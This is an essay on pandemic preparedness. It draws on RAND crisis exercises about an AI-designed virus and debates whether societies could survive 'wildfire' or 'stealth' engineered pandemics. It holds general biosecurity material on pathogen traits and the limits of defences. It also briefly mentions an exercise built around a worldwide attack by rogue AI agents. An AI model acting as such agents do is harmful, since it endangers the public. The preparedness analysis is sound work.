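Crisis exercises test whether officials can agree on how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that the research organisation RAND held with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a global pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants play the US president's senior national security advisers, who discuss options from their staff and recommend a course of action.

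Players' recommendations depended on how they answered a few contested questions. They disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or merely added to it, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also had to judge when to threaten a rival or retaliate against it, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

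It is reasonable to debate restricting AI models or deterring a rival, since either might prevent a second release, but settling that debate would do little for people who were already catching the virus. Slowing the first epidemic requires tests, protective equipment and fewer contacts. A government that suspects an attack may have to work on both problems at once with the same few senior people, which causes delays that ordinary epidemic models leave out.

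Players named better disease surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. A government would have to build most of this capability before an outbreak.

Richard Girven, one of the report's authors, says the exercises are meant for preparedness, not prediction. That seems right, because players recommend measures but don't carry them out, so their discussions can't establish how long a real response would take or whether the public would comply. Players also don't face real deaths, exhaustion or blame. Role-play is better at exposing missing plans and unsettled questions. Arguments that recur across ten groups are unlikely to result from one group's personalities.

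RAND's exercises on cyberattacks also focus on the top of government. The companion report *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the format, each with a worldwide attack by rogue AI agents. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. Nobody in these exercises plays a nurse or a power-station engineer deciding whether to go to work.

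### The case for human resilience

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks some prominent writers greatly exaggerate the risk from biology. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he examines the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a one in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

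Thorstad mainly argues that the burden of proof lies with Ord, whose risk estimate is high and doubted by many specialists. Ord supports it mostly with familiar facts about laboratory accidents and cheaper biotechnology, none of which shows that anyone could make a disease capable of ending civilisation. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, yet an expert whom Thorstad quotes concluded that they never produced one that would change the outcome of a battle. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law extrapolation, which Thorstad also distrusts, gives a much lower risk than Ord does.

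He adds that plagues that killed a quarter to a half of the people in a region did not destroy civilisation there. Controls in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have reduced Covid-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020, and vaccines arrived before the pandemic ended.

The 67-fold reduction is less reassuring than it looks, because it amounts to only about six doublings. If cases doubled every three days, the controls prevented about 18 days of growth. That was a great achievement in one province, but the virus had already spread to the rest of the world. A reader of Thorstad's post also objected that COVID-19 is the wrong comparison, because it killed far fewer than 5 percent of those it infected. The relevant test is how societies would cope with the rare pandemic that kills more than half of those it infects. Thorstad could fairly answer that nobody has shown how likely such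 a pandemic is, but his case would then rest much more on the difficulty of making the disease than on the strength of the response.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, writes that his team set out to test whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They began with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe them out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

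The team did not fully confirm their hypothesis. They concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help spread the pathogens worldwide. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves when they saw what was happening. Vermeer considers extinction possible but extremely hard to bring about, and says it could not happen by accident.

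Both arguments are mainly about extinction or permanent collapse, so someone could accept them and still expect an epidemic to kill billions. A limit on deaths that still leaves only 800,000 survivors barely reduces the expected death toll.

### Pandemics that would defeat the usual responses

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that an attacker could cause a pandemic against which present defences would fail. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, describes two kinds of such pandemic.

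A "wildfire" pandemic is fast, obvious and very deadly. Most people could stay at home, but only while others supplied food, water, power and policing. If too many of those workers died or refused to risk infecting their families, households would run out of supplies and go out to look for them, spreading the disease further. Gopal and colleagues point out that this could happen even while cases were falling, if workers believed the danger was too great.

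Vaccines would probably not come in time. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery, while the US government's ambitious target for making a new vaccine widely available is 130 days. Ordinary N95 masks wouldn't be enough either, because in practice they block only 79 to 90 percent of coronavirus particles when people wear them correctly. If an unprotected worker has a 5 percent chance of infection each day, a mask that reduces this by 90 percent would still leave a 39 percent chance of infection over 100 working days. Equipment that reduces it by 99.9 percent would leave a 0.5 percent chance.

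Omicron is an imperfect guide, because most people in those countries had some immunity and no longer feared the virus much. Sumner and Shulman would expect a far stronger reaction to a disease that killed a third of its victims. Gopal and colleagues agree that people would be terrified, but think terror could keep them from working at power stations as well as from eating at restaurants. In the plateau models, fear always helps, because the models don't include essential work. Nobody knows how many workers would stay away. The European institutions that survived the Black Death didn't depend on electricity or on food from distant suppliers.

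A "stealth" pandemic spreads quickly with mild symptoms or none, then causes severe illness years later. An imagined virus of this kind led Sumner to concede an exception. Vermeer's isolated communities would offer little protection, because people would have no reason to isolate themselves until the virus had reached them.

Thorstad's question about whether anyone could make such a disease still applies. Gopal and colleagues answer that some of the necessary traits already occur together in nature. One highly contagious rabbit virus kills 80 to 100 percent of infected adults, and young rabbits spread it without symptoms. This shows that the combination is possible in one species, but it does not show that an attacker could produce it in a human disease.

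### Where the two sides differ

On societal response, Thorstad and Vermeer disagree with Gopal and colleagues most about what will still be possible once the danger is clear. Thorstad and Vermeer assume that enough people will still be uninfected, and enough services still running, for societies to protect themselves. Gopal and colleagues describe one pandemic in which the warning comes too late and another in which it comes at once but essential workers stop working. A deadlier disease gives everyone more reason to stay at home, including essential workers, so severity alone doesn't determine whether a society can protect itself.

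Gopal and colleagues think that collapse is avoidable, that most of the necessary technology exists, and that prepared countries could become highly resistant. Essential workers would need far better protective equipment, and everyone else could stay at home until there was enough for them too. To detect a stealth pandemic, laboratories would routinely sequence genetic material and look for unfamiliar pathogens that were spreading fast. Better ventilation and germicidal lights would slow transmission indoors.

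Routine sequencing would also provide the early warning that RAND's players wanted most. But officials would then have to impose costly restrictions while hospitals were empty and nobody had died, based on scientists' predictions of harm, which might be wrong.
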